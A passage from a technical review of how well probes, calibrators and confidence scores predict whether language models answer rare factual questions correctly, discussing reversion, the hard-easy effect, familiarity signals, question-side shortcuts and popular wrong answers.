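A trained predictor may also become overconfident because it falls back on a default when its input is unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs tended to move towards a constant close to the best single prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a predictor of whether answers are right, that prediction is the share of right answers in its training set.

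One proposed explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants added at each layer. During training, these constants settle near the best single prediction for all the training data. A simple probe could behave the same way, since it adds a constant to a weighted sum of activations. If a rare name contributes little to the sum, the score depends mostly on the constant.

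Suppose a language model answers 80% of head questions and 20% of tail questions correctly. A predictor trained on the head questions that reverted completely to their average would give every tail question a score of 0.80. It would be overconfident by 0.60, compared with 0.44 under label shift. It would also be unable to rank the tail questions, because they would all have the same score. Label shift leaves ranking intact, so AUROC on the tail can help a developer distinguish it from reversion.

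Complete reversion seems unlikely for rare facts, because a question about an obscure film's director has the same wording as one about a famous film's, and only the name is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to reversion, such as inputs designed to fool a network, and could not say exactly when it occurs.

When a question is unfamiliar, language models that have been fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) revert to a default set by the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data, rather than by the average of the whole set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B to judge whether an answer was correct. In both versions, half of the training answers to familiar questions were right and half were wrong. The training answers to unfamiliar questions were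 all right in the first version and all wrong in the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first version's scores rose towards 1 and the second's fell towards 0, whether the answer being judged was right or wrong.

The choice of training answers therefore matters a great deal. A second experiment compared two models trained to score the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries. The model trained on text from GPT-3.5, which knew many facts that Llama 2 7B did not, greatly overrated text about unfamiliar subjects. The model trained on Llama 2 7B's own writing, which was mostly wrong about such subjects, did not overrate it. A knowledge-awareness predictor normally learns from the model's own answers, which should help. But if the training questions are all about famous subjects, the predictor has few unfamiliar examples from which to learn a low default prediction.

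### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation for this hard-easy effect is noise. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does from easy questions to hard ones, so it is too low on easy questions and too high on hard ones, even if it is right on average.

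The worked example produces this effect if the developer calibrates on an equal mix of head and tail questions. The high score is then 0.80 and the low score 0.20, and the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the mix. Its average score is 0.61 on the head, where accuracy is 0.80, and 0.39 on the tail, where accuracy is 0.20. Adding tail questions to the calibration set reduces overconfidence on the tail from 0.44 to 0.19, but makes the predictor underconfident on the head by 0.19. The developer could remove both errors only by calibrating separately for each popularity group.

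Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the effect in eleven models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. Their test varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, the models were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%.

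Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 1 if confidence doesn't respond to difficulty and 0 if it follows difficulty fully. The chat models averaged 0.73, about the same as the predictor in the worked example, and the reasoning models averaged 0.17. This advantage may not carry over to rare facts. The life-expectancy question includes the margin, which indicates how hard the question is, but a question about an obscure person doesn't indicate how often that person appeared in the training text.

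*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models on standard and hard tasks. For all twelve, confidence minus accuracy was higher on the hard tasks. It rose from 0.108 to 0.372 for the GPT model. The Claude model went from slightly underconfident on the standard tasks (−0.025) to overconfident on the hard ones (0.196).

### When a predictor is underconfident on the tail

Conversely, a predictor that was calibrated on the head becomes underconfident on the tail if its average score falls by more than accuracy does. This can happen when the score responds to rarity but accuracy does not, as with PopQA's easily guessed country questions. On these questions, a predictor that gives lower scores to obscure subjects would be underconfident, as would a fine-tuned predictor that has learned a low default for unfamiliar questions.

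Refusals can have a similar effect. If a model declines many of the tail questions it can't answer, as GPT-4 did in the Head-to-Tail benchmark, its accuracy on the questions it does answer falls much less than the share of facts it knows. A predictor whose average score fell as steeply as that share would be underconfident about the answers users see.

Label shift can also make a predictor's scores too low. This happens when a developer calibrates it on questions the model usually gets wrong, then uses it on questions the model usually gets right. On *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark for tools that mark made-up passages in a text, the tool PsiloQA did best on datasets where made-up content was common and flagged far too much where it was rare. A predictor calibrated on the hardest tail questions could similarly underestimate the model's accuracy on moderately rare ones.

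When accuracy is very low, a predictor can be overconfident by much more than it can be underconfident. If a model answers 5% of the questions in a stratum correctly, the predictor's average score can be at most 0.05 too low but up to 0.95 too high.

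## Whether predictors read knowledge, familiarity or the form of the question

Whether a predictor's scores fall far enough on rare facts depends on which signals the scores reflect. Suppose a model correctly answers "In what year was Albert Einstein born?" Any of three signals could have predicted the correct answer. The first is the model's knowledge of the fact. The second is its familiarity with the entity, since Einstein's name appears very often in its training data. The third is question-side cues, which are features such as topic or relation that any reader could see. Here, the question asks for a birth year, which the model may usually get right.

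On popular questions the three signals mostly agree, so a predictor can do well by using any of them. On rare facts they separate.

| The score responds to | Obscure entity, common relation | Famous entity, rare relation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the fact | Low if the model lacks the fact | Low if the model lacks the fact |
| Familiarity | Low, even if the model has the fact or can guess it | High, even if the model lacks the fact |
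| Question-side cues | As high as for a famous entity | Low only if the predictor has learned that the relation is hard |

"Who directed it?" has the same form for famous and obscure films, so a predictor that uses only the relation gives every film the same score. If a developer calibrated it on famous films, it would be as overconfident on obscure ones as a predictor that reverts to its training average. A familiarity score would fall for the obscure films, but it would have stayed high when GPT-4 misidentified the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, because Trinity is well known.

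A model can recognise a famous entity without knowing every fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on facts such as the founding years of universities, museums and bridges. The gap between recognising a name and knowing the year widened as entities became more prominent. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. *LMEnt* (2025) similarly found that accuracy correlates more strongly with the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer than with the subject's page views.

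The signal a predictor uses probably depends on its training questions. If they are all about famous entities, familiarity varies little and barely helps separate right answers from wrong ones, so training will favour question-side cues. Familiarity is much more useful in a mixed set such as PopQA, where it varies a lot.

### KEEN, a score for each entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, introduced KEEN, a probe that estimates how much a model knows about an entity from its name alone. They tested it on models of the time, such as Pythia and Llama 2. It works as follows:

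1. The model reads "This document describes Napoleon". The probe uses the activations at the last token of the name.
2. It takes these activations from three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model.
3. It rescales each number to lie between 0 and 1 across subjects, then averages the three layers into one vector, z.
4. It computes the score σ(θ · z). Here θ is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
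5. Training chooses the weights that minimise the squared difference between the score and the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly.

The data covered 3,472 PopQA subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each. Pythia 12B, for instance, answered 67% of the questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for Washington was 0.67.

On test subjects, KEEN's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model, while page views reached at most 0.32. But raw page views are a weak baseline, because a few extremely popular pages can dominate a linear correlation. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, with a threshold. KEEN still did better in every test, but only by 0.66 to 0.65 for Vicuna 13B's biographies.

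The subjects were split into training and test sets at random, not by popularity, so both sets had about the same mix of popular and obscure subjects. The result therefore doesn't show how well KEEN would perform on subjects from a popularity range missing from its training data. The result is also a correlation, which, like AUROC, can't show whether the predictor is overconfident.

Gottesman and Geva plotted scores against accuracy. The scores tended to be too high for subjects the model knew little about and too low for those it knew well. A perfectly calibrated predictor would produce a similar plot, so this pattern isn't enough to show a hard-easy effect. If a predictor is calibrated, the slope of its scores against actual accuracy equals the square of their correlation. With a correlation of 0.64, the slope is 0.41. Sorting subjects by the model's measured accuracy therefore makes even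 a calibrated predictor look overconfident where accuracy is low, unless its predictions are perfect. A fair test has to sort subjects by something fixed in advance, such as popularity.

KEEN gives the same score to every question about an entity, so the score can't change when a question asks about a rare relation. Gottesman and Geva point out that KEEN might estimate a model to be 55% accurate about Napoleon without identifying that the model can't name the military academy he attended.

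It is also unclear how much of KEEN's score reflects knowledge. One version of the probe translates the activations into words from the model's vocabulary. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the score, while numbers and word fragments often lowered it. Pythia 12B averaged 35% accuracy over all subjects but 60% on Charlton Athletic and 75% on AC Milan, both of which scored highly on "Players". Gottesman and Geva interpret such groups as clusters of knowledge. But both subjects are easily recognized as football clubs, and questions about clubs may be easier, so part of the correlation could come from the type of entity.

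A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that KEEN tracks what a model has learned. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 subjects, one subject at a time. Average accuracy on those subjects rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. The higher score could reflect either knowledge or familiarity, because the paragraphs contain the subject's name as well as the facts.

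The same training made the model worse at questions about other subjects, while those subjects' KEEN scores hardly changed. In 85 such cases that the researchers selected, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When they copied the subject's activations from a middle layer to a point near the end of the model, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average, so the information was still stored but the later layers had stopped producing it.

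Knowing a fact can mean storing it or being able to retrieve it when asked, and a model must retrieve a fact to answer correctly. The difference may matter most for rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared the most and least popular fifths of a set of facts in 13 models. In ten of them, popularity affected the recall of stored facts more than it affected storage. Even a probe that detected storage perfectly would then overestimate how often a model answers correctly on rare facts.

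### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for familiarity directly, using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept.

They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known ones. They then chose the feature whose smallest difference across the four entity types was largest. To find a feature for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction and applied the same rule.

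This labelling reflects familiarity with an entity more than knowledge of particular facts about it. A film can count as known because the model gets its director and genre right, even if the model doesn't know its running time. Discarding entities with just one correct attribute also makes known and unknown entities easier to separate than they would be in practice.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by changing the features' strength in the chat versions of the models. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, far more than strengthening random features did. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and could make the model invent facts about a player who does not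 exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals. The interventions were also strong, at around twice the normal size of the activations in the Gemma models.

The features also affect recall. In these models, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry attributes such as a player's team from the name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name. Familiarity can therefore help determine whether the model retrieves a fact, though a model may find a name familiar without having learned the fact in question.

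The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active for 53% of the songs in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-entity feature was active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. As expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often in all three models, but it was inactive for nearly half the songs in the Gemma models. Some new titles may resemble older ones.

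Alternatively, the features might only measure how predictable a name is. After "The Beatles song 'Yellow", the word "Submarine" is easy to predict, whereas the next part of an obscure name usually isn't. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's strength with the probability the model had given the token. They found correlations of at most 0.067 and concluded that predictability alone can't explain the features.

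This test is weaker than it looks for the known-entity feature, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. If we treat the feature as either on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability between those tokens and the rest would give a correlation of only about 0.08, so the observed 0.067 could reflect a large difference. The correlations for the unknown-entity feature were close to zero in both Gemma models, which is clearer evidence against the rival explanation. A test restricted to entity names would be more convincing.

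Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model doesn't refuse. The best feature in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. This feature is closer to a signal of knowledge but much less reliable.

### Why familiarity is easier to detect

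*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same entities in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19 of them.

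The strict grading counted some answers as wrong because they were cut short. Under looser grading, the figures were 6 and 33 of the 42. Even so, a developer who treated the smallest model's familiarity signal as a probability of being right would get a score near 1 for athletes on whom the model was right 14% of the time. It was much harder to separate right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but Brzezinka calls this figure suggestive because the results varied so much between models and grading rules.

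Research on training frequency may help explain why. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations for which one linear formula can turn the activations for a subject into those for its answer, as from "France" to "Paris". They measured the formula's quality by how often they could use it to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative. Across relations, this quality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66).

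They then tried to estimate the counts from these measurements. Their estimates of how often an answer had appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and answer had appeared together, the count most closely tied to whether a model remembers a fact, were barely better than guessing the average. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the joint counts varied less and guessing the average already worked fairly well. Still, the results suggest that it can be easier to recover how common a name is than how common a fact is.

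Familiarity may also depend on when an entity appeared in training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, replacing the real names with made-up ones. The average activations for the six sets lay in training order. A direction that separated names that had appeared in training from names that hadn't also put the sets in this order, and extra training on a set moved that set further along the direction. The researchers suggest that the known-entity signal might be part of a richer record that includes training order. If so, two equally rare entities could receive different scores because one appeared later in training. The experiment used only fine-tuning, so the effect could be weaker for facts spread throughout the pretraining text.

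### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Unlike familiarity, question-side cues don't depend on the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success these cues explain.

They give each question to sBERT, a small text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether a different model, such as Llama 3 8B, will answer correctly. The classifier sees nothing of Llama's activations. Its performance is the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. To estimate the part that comes from the model, they subtract:

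model-side contribution ≈ performance of the probe on Llama's activations − AQE

They describe several shortcuts that could let the text-only classifier succeed:

- Some questions have several right answers but accept only one. The dataset ParaRel asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and accepts only physics, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn to expect failure whenever a question asks for someone's field.
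- The type of question affects the chance of a lucky guess. On the dataset Mintaka, Llama 3 8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right and 40% of those with numerical answers.
- Accuracy differs by topic and relation. In ParaRel, it is close to 0% for some relations and close to 100% for others.

Uneven accuracy across relations can inflate a predictor's AUROC. Suppose a test set is split evenly between two relations, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly on one and 10% on the other. A predictor that outputs 0.9 for every question on the easy relation and 0.1 for every question on the hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But within each relation its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every entity the same score.

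The table shows AUROC for Llama 3 8B on the original test questions and on versions that remove some of the shortcuts. The differences are calculated before rounding.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Question text only (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, unseen relations | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
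| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, unseen topics, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |

On the original ParaRel questions, the text-only classifier does almost as well as the probe. Both do much worse on unseen relations, so the probe's high score depended heavily on relations in its training data. The result was similar for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the probe's score fell from 0.899 to 0.687.

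Seo and colleagues also tested token probabilities after telling the model to answer in one word. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original questions and 0.731 on unseen relations, where it outperformed the probe. It may have been less affected by the change in relations because a single confidence value can carry little information about a question's topic.

None of these tests changes the popularity of the entities. If the questions used the same relations but rarer entities, the relation cues would still separate easy kinds of question from hard ones. A probe that relied on these cues could therefore keep a respectable AUROC on long-tail facts even if nearly all its scores were too high.

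### Do the two contributions add up?

The subtraction assumes that a probe's performance is the sum of a question-side part and a model-side part. The ParaRel results cast doubt on this, because the estimated model-side part roughly doubles, from 0.062 to 0.128, when only the test questions change. Seo and colleagues suggest that the probe relies more on model-side information when question-side cues are weaker, but the language model and the relations used to train the probe are the same in both tests.

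A simpler explanation is that AUROC can't exceed 1. The text alone gives 0.826, which leaves 0.174 to gain, and the probe gains 35% of that. On unseen relations, the text alone gives 0.576, and the probe gains 30% of the remaining 0.424. By that measure, the model-side contribution hardly changes. Its apparent doubling therefore depends on the choice of scale, though this scale isn't necessarily the right one either.

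The information in the question text and in the language model's activations also overlaps. For a question about Einstein, even a small text encoder may have learned that the name is famous. The subtraction then treats familiarity as a question-side cue, although the activations contain it too. If the text and activations carried exactly the same information, the estimated model-side part would be zero, even if the activations alone predicted correctness well.

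The subtraction can also overstate the model's awareness of its own knowledge. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters and might miss something that a well-informed reader would see in a question, such as that a place is a tiny village. The probe could find this in Llama's activations, and the subtraction would then count it as self-awareness. The difference is therefore best read as how much the activations add to one particular text encoder. It doesn't separate knowledge from familiarity.

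Kadavath and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, which avoids some of these problems because the question text is identical. The model-specific effect they found was small.

### Question-only probes on new kinds of question

Another way to separate the signals is to train a probe on one set of questions and test it on another, where the cues it learned from the first set's questions may no longer work. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on TriviaQA, using activations from the end of the question. They compared these probes with classifiers that used only an OpenAI text embedding of the question.

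On new TriviaQA questions, the text classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models. On questions about birth years, the countries of cities and Olympic medals, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.846 on TriviaQA to 0.673 on birth years, while the probe's fell from 0.796 to 0.760. The text classifier had evidently learned cues specific to TriviaQA.

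Probes don't always work as well on new sets of questions. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on nine sets of medical questions in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* Probes trained on one set had an AUROC of 0.624 on that set and 0.558 on others. Training on several sets and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 activation values raised the AUROC on an unseen set to 0.689. Keeping 250 values at random gave 0.677, so most of the gain came from limiting how closely the probe could fit the peculiarities of its training data.

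How much the wording of a question reveals about its difficulty also depends on the task. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that saw only the question text had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on the medical exam questions of MedQA. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that on logical reasoning tasks, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than any probe used before the answer. Apart from the relation and the name, the wording of factual questions usually contains less information about difficulty.

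The birth-year questions in *No Answer Needed* all have nearly the same form, giving a person's name, occupation and country and asking for the year of birth. The probes' AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83 must therefore come mostly from something about the person, but that could still be familiarity. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers, the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest to those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. A score that measured only knowledge of the fact would have been high for all four.

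In one of the highest-scoring wrong answers, the model said that A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892 instead of 1882. Familiarity with Milne would also explain that score. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors based on real associations with a subject occur mainly when the subject is popular.

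## Confident errors that favour popular answers

A language model can give a famous answer to a question about an obscure subject. Suppose a model has to name the birthplace of a little-known basketball player and doesn't know it. It might say Chicago, which its training text mentions far more often than most players' home towns. Token probabilities and stated confidence depend on the answer as well as the question, so a familiar answer could keep both high even when the subject is unfamiliar. Both would then fall less than accuracy does between popular and rare facts, as the usual argument for overconfidence assumes.

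A model that lacks a fact can give a popular wrong answer in at least two ways. It can give an answer that is common for that kind of question, such as a large city. It can also give a name that often appears with the subject in a different role, such as a film's producer instead of its director.

### Wrong answers about films, songs and players

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for both patterns in three sets of Wikidata facts: the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They measured an entity's popularity by its number of sitelinks, and the association between two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

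The subjects become less popular from films to players, while the right answers become more popular. Among the questions ChatGPT answered correctly, the median film had 22 sitelinks and its director had 28. The median player had 9 sitelinks and his birthplace had 132. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for three of the models.

| Model | Films | Songs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.2%, 0.99 | 71.9%, 0.95 | 35.0%, 0.79 |
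| Llama 3 8B | 71.5%, 0.90 | 36.4%, 0.79 | 13.4%, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.7%, 0.88 | 18.5%, 0.84 | 7.8%, 0.80 |

Confidence falls much less than accuracy in every row. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy is 36 points lower on players than on films, but its confidence is only 8 points lower, so its overconfidence grows from 0.44 to 0.72.

Some of this overconfidence arises because Ni and colleagues calculated confidence by averaging the probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If a model gives "Los" a probability of 0.30 and then "Angeles" 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.30, but the average is 0.65. The later parts of a well-known name are easy to predict, so averaging tends to favour long popular names whether or not they are right.

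In the five open models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 48–64% of errors about films, 44–60% of errors about songs and 69–79% of errors about players. Only the figures for players clearly support Ni and colleagues' interpretation that the models favour familiar names. If a model picked wrong directors at random from the correct answers to the film questions, the wrong director would be more popular than the right one about half the time.

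ChatGPT's errors about films favoured less popular answers. Its wrong directors had a median of 5 sitelinks, against 21 for the directors it should have named. Its wrong birthplaces had a median of 186, against 75 for the right ones, and it often repeated the same cities, so only 13% of its 8,667 wrong birthplaces were distinct. A default to large cities explains these birthplace errors well. For films, 79% of the wrong directors were distinct, so ChatGPT did not seem to be defaulting to a handful of famous directors.

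The models less often confused the right answer with something else connected to the subject, at least for films. In only 5–10% of the open models' errors about films, the wrong director appeared with the film in more articles than the right one did. The share was 9–16% for songs and 33–47% for players' birthplaces. The figure for players is probably high because few articles mention a player together with his birthplace. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the median number of articles mentioning the player with the right city was one, and any city he had played in could easily exceed that.

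### Confidence in wrong answers

The popularity of wrong answers matters for a predictor only if it raises the confidence score. To test this, Ni and colleagues calculated partial rank correlations between confidence and three measures: the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and the number of articles that mention both. Each correlation controls for the other two measures. The table gives the range across models for wrong answers only.

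| Measure | Films | Songs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning subject and answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, all six models were more confident in wrong answers that appeared with the subject in more articles. ChatGPT had the strongest correlations. The correlations were no weaker in larger models. For films, the correlation was 0.20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.23 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The answer's own popularity correlated less consistently with confidence, and for ChatGPT the correlation was slightly negative.

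For basketball players, the correlations with the answer's popularity and with shared articles almost disappear. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the cities the models named were popular and nearly all the article counts were tiny, which left little variation in either measure. They left out the Qwen2.5 models here because their accuracy was low. Wrong answers about players still received high scores. For example, Qwen2 7B had an average confidence of 0.75 on these questions but an accuracy of 10%. The weak correlations mean only that popularity doesn't predict which wrong cities get the highest scores.

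The dataset with the clearest preference for popular answers is also the one where popularity explains the least about confidence. These correlations don't establish that popularity causes the confidence. A better test would change how often a name appears in the training text and measure the scores again.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't avoid the problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), researchers gave models answers and asked them to rate their confidence in each. A correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it rated its own answer about as highly as the correct one. Answers of the wrong type, such as a date when the question asks for a person, scored much lower, so stated confidence seems more useful for detecting implausible answers than plausible errors.

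### A calibrator that uses co-occurrence

Models are more confident in a wrong answer when it appears with the subject in several articles, but right answers appear with the subject in even more. For Llama 3 8B, the median number of articles mentioning both the subject and the answer was 11 for right answers about films and 0 for wrong ones, compared with 27 and 1 for songs and 4 and 1 for players. This count can therefore help a predictor spot errors.

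Ni and colleagues trained a calibrator, a small neural network that estimates the chance that an answer is right. Its two inputs were the model's confidence and the number of shared articles. For comparison, they trained an identical network on confidence alone. They trained a separate calibrator for each model and dataset on half the questions and tested it on the other half. They then tested each calibrator, without retraining it, on the same model's answers to a different dataset, which gave 36 combinations. The results in the table are based on the natural proportion of right and wrong answers.

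| Calibrator | Tested on | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.836 |
| Confidence only | same dataset | 0.031 | 0.103 | 0.835 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | same dataset | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.876 |
| Confidence only | another dataset | 0.137 | 0.144 | 0.828 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | another dataset | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.845 |

On the same dataset, fitting the scores to known right and wrong answers accounts for all the improvement in calibration, while co-occurrence improves the ranking. The main result in *Popular but Wrong* is that adding popularity cuts average confidence on wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, on test sets that the researchers had partly balanced between right and wrong answers. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that uses no popularity data, already cuts it to 0.305 on the same test sets.

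Co-occurrence counts also add evidence that the model doesn't have. If no Wikipedia article mentions both the film and the director, the answer is probably wrong, so counting articles is a crude form of fact-checking. A system that can look up the counts could often look up the answer as well. When Ni and colleagues had the models estimate the counts themselves, most of the benefit disappeared. On the partly balanced test sets, the calibrator that used confidence alone correctly classified 77.1% of answers as right or wrong. Adding the models' own estimates raised this to 78.2%, while adding the real counts raised it to 82.6%.

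### Moving the calibrator to other facts

The transfer test is the most useful part of the study for judging predictors on unfamiliar kinds of fact. On another dataset, which covers a different relation, the confidence-only calibrator's ECE rises from 0.031 to 0.137, while its AUROC hardly changes, from 0.835 to 0.828.

The steady AUROC is almost inevitable, because a calibrator whose only input is confidence can barely change the order of the answers. The result therefore doesn't establish label shift, in which the datasets would differ only in base accuracy. It shows how easily a calibrated score can lose its calibration while still ranking answers about as well.

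The large differences in accuracy probably explain much of the damage. Llama 3 8B is right 72% of the time on films but only 13% of the time on players, so a calibrator trained on films should be overconfident on players, and one trained on players should be underconfident on films. ECE counts both kinds of error, and Ni and colleagues report only the average over all moves between datasets, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.137 is overconfidence. Correcting the odds for each dataset's accuracy might remove some of the error, but they didn't try this.

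Adding co-occurrence raises AUROC on the new dataset from 0.828 to 0.845 but slightly worsens ECE, from 0.137 to 0.147. One likely reason is that the same count means different things for different relations. Four shared articles is typical of a correct birthplace but low for a correct performer, so a calibrator that learned from songs would treat four as a sign of error. When the calibrator was applied to another model on the same dataset, where counts keep their meaning, co-occurrence improved both AUROC, from 0.830 to 0.861, and ECE, from 0.114 to 0.106.

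Giving a predictor information about popularity is therefore not enough to keep it calibrated on a new kind of fact. The datasets differ in the relations they cover as well as in popularity, so the test can't isolate the effect of changing popularity alone.

### Errors that depend on the subject and errors that don't

Article counts are an outside measure of association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports a way to measure it inside the model. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To complete such a sentence from memory, a model must use attention to carry information from the person's name to the end of the sentence. The test has four steps:

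1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens.
2. They block attention to the name and record the probabilities again.
3. They measure how much the probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is zero if nothing changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.
4. They average this change over all the correct answers and use the average as a cut-off.

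A wrong answer is an associated hallucination if it depends on the subject's name at least as much as an average correct answer does, and an unassociated hallucination if it depends on the name less. For example, a model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together. If it gives Portland as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston, her name probably had little influence on the answer.

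The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Because it is an average, some correct answers must fall below it, so the unassociated group may include errors that depend quite heavily on the name. With this cut-off, 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated. The researchers divided people into three popularity groups by page views, and the proportions differed greatly between the groups.

| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
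|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors on the least popular people and 29% on the most popular, because a model must have learned something about a person before that knowledge can mislead it.

The researchers then measured how well several predictors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. They trained separate probes for each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

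| Predictor | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

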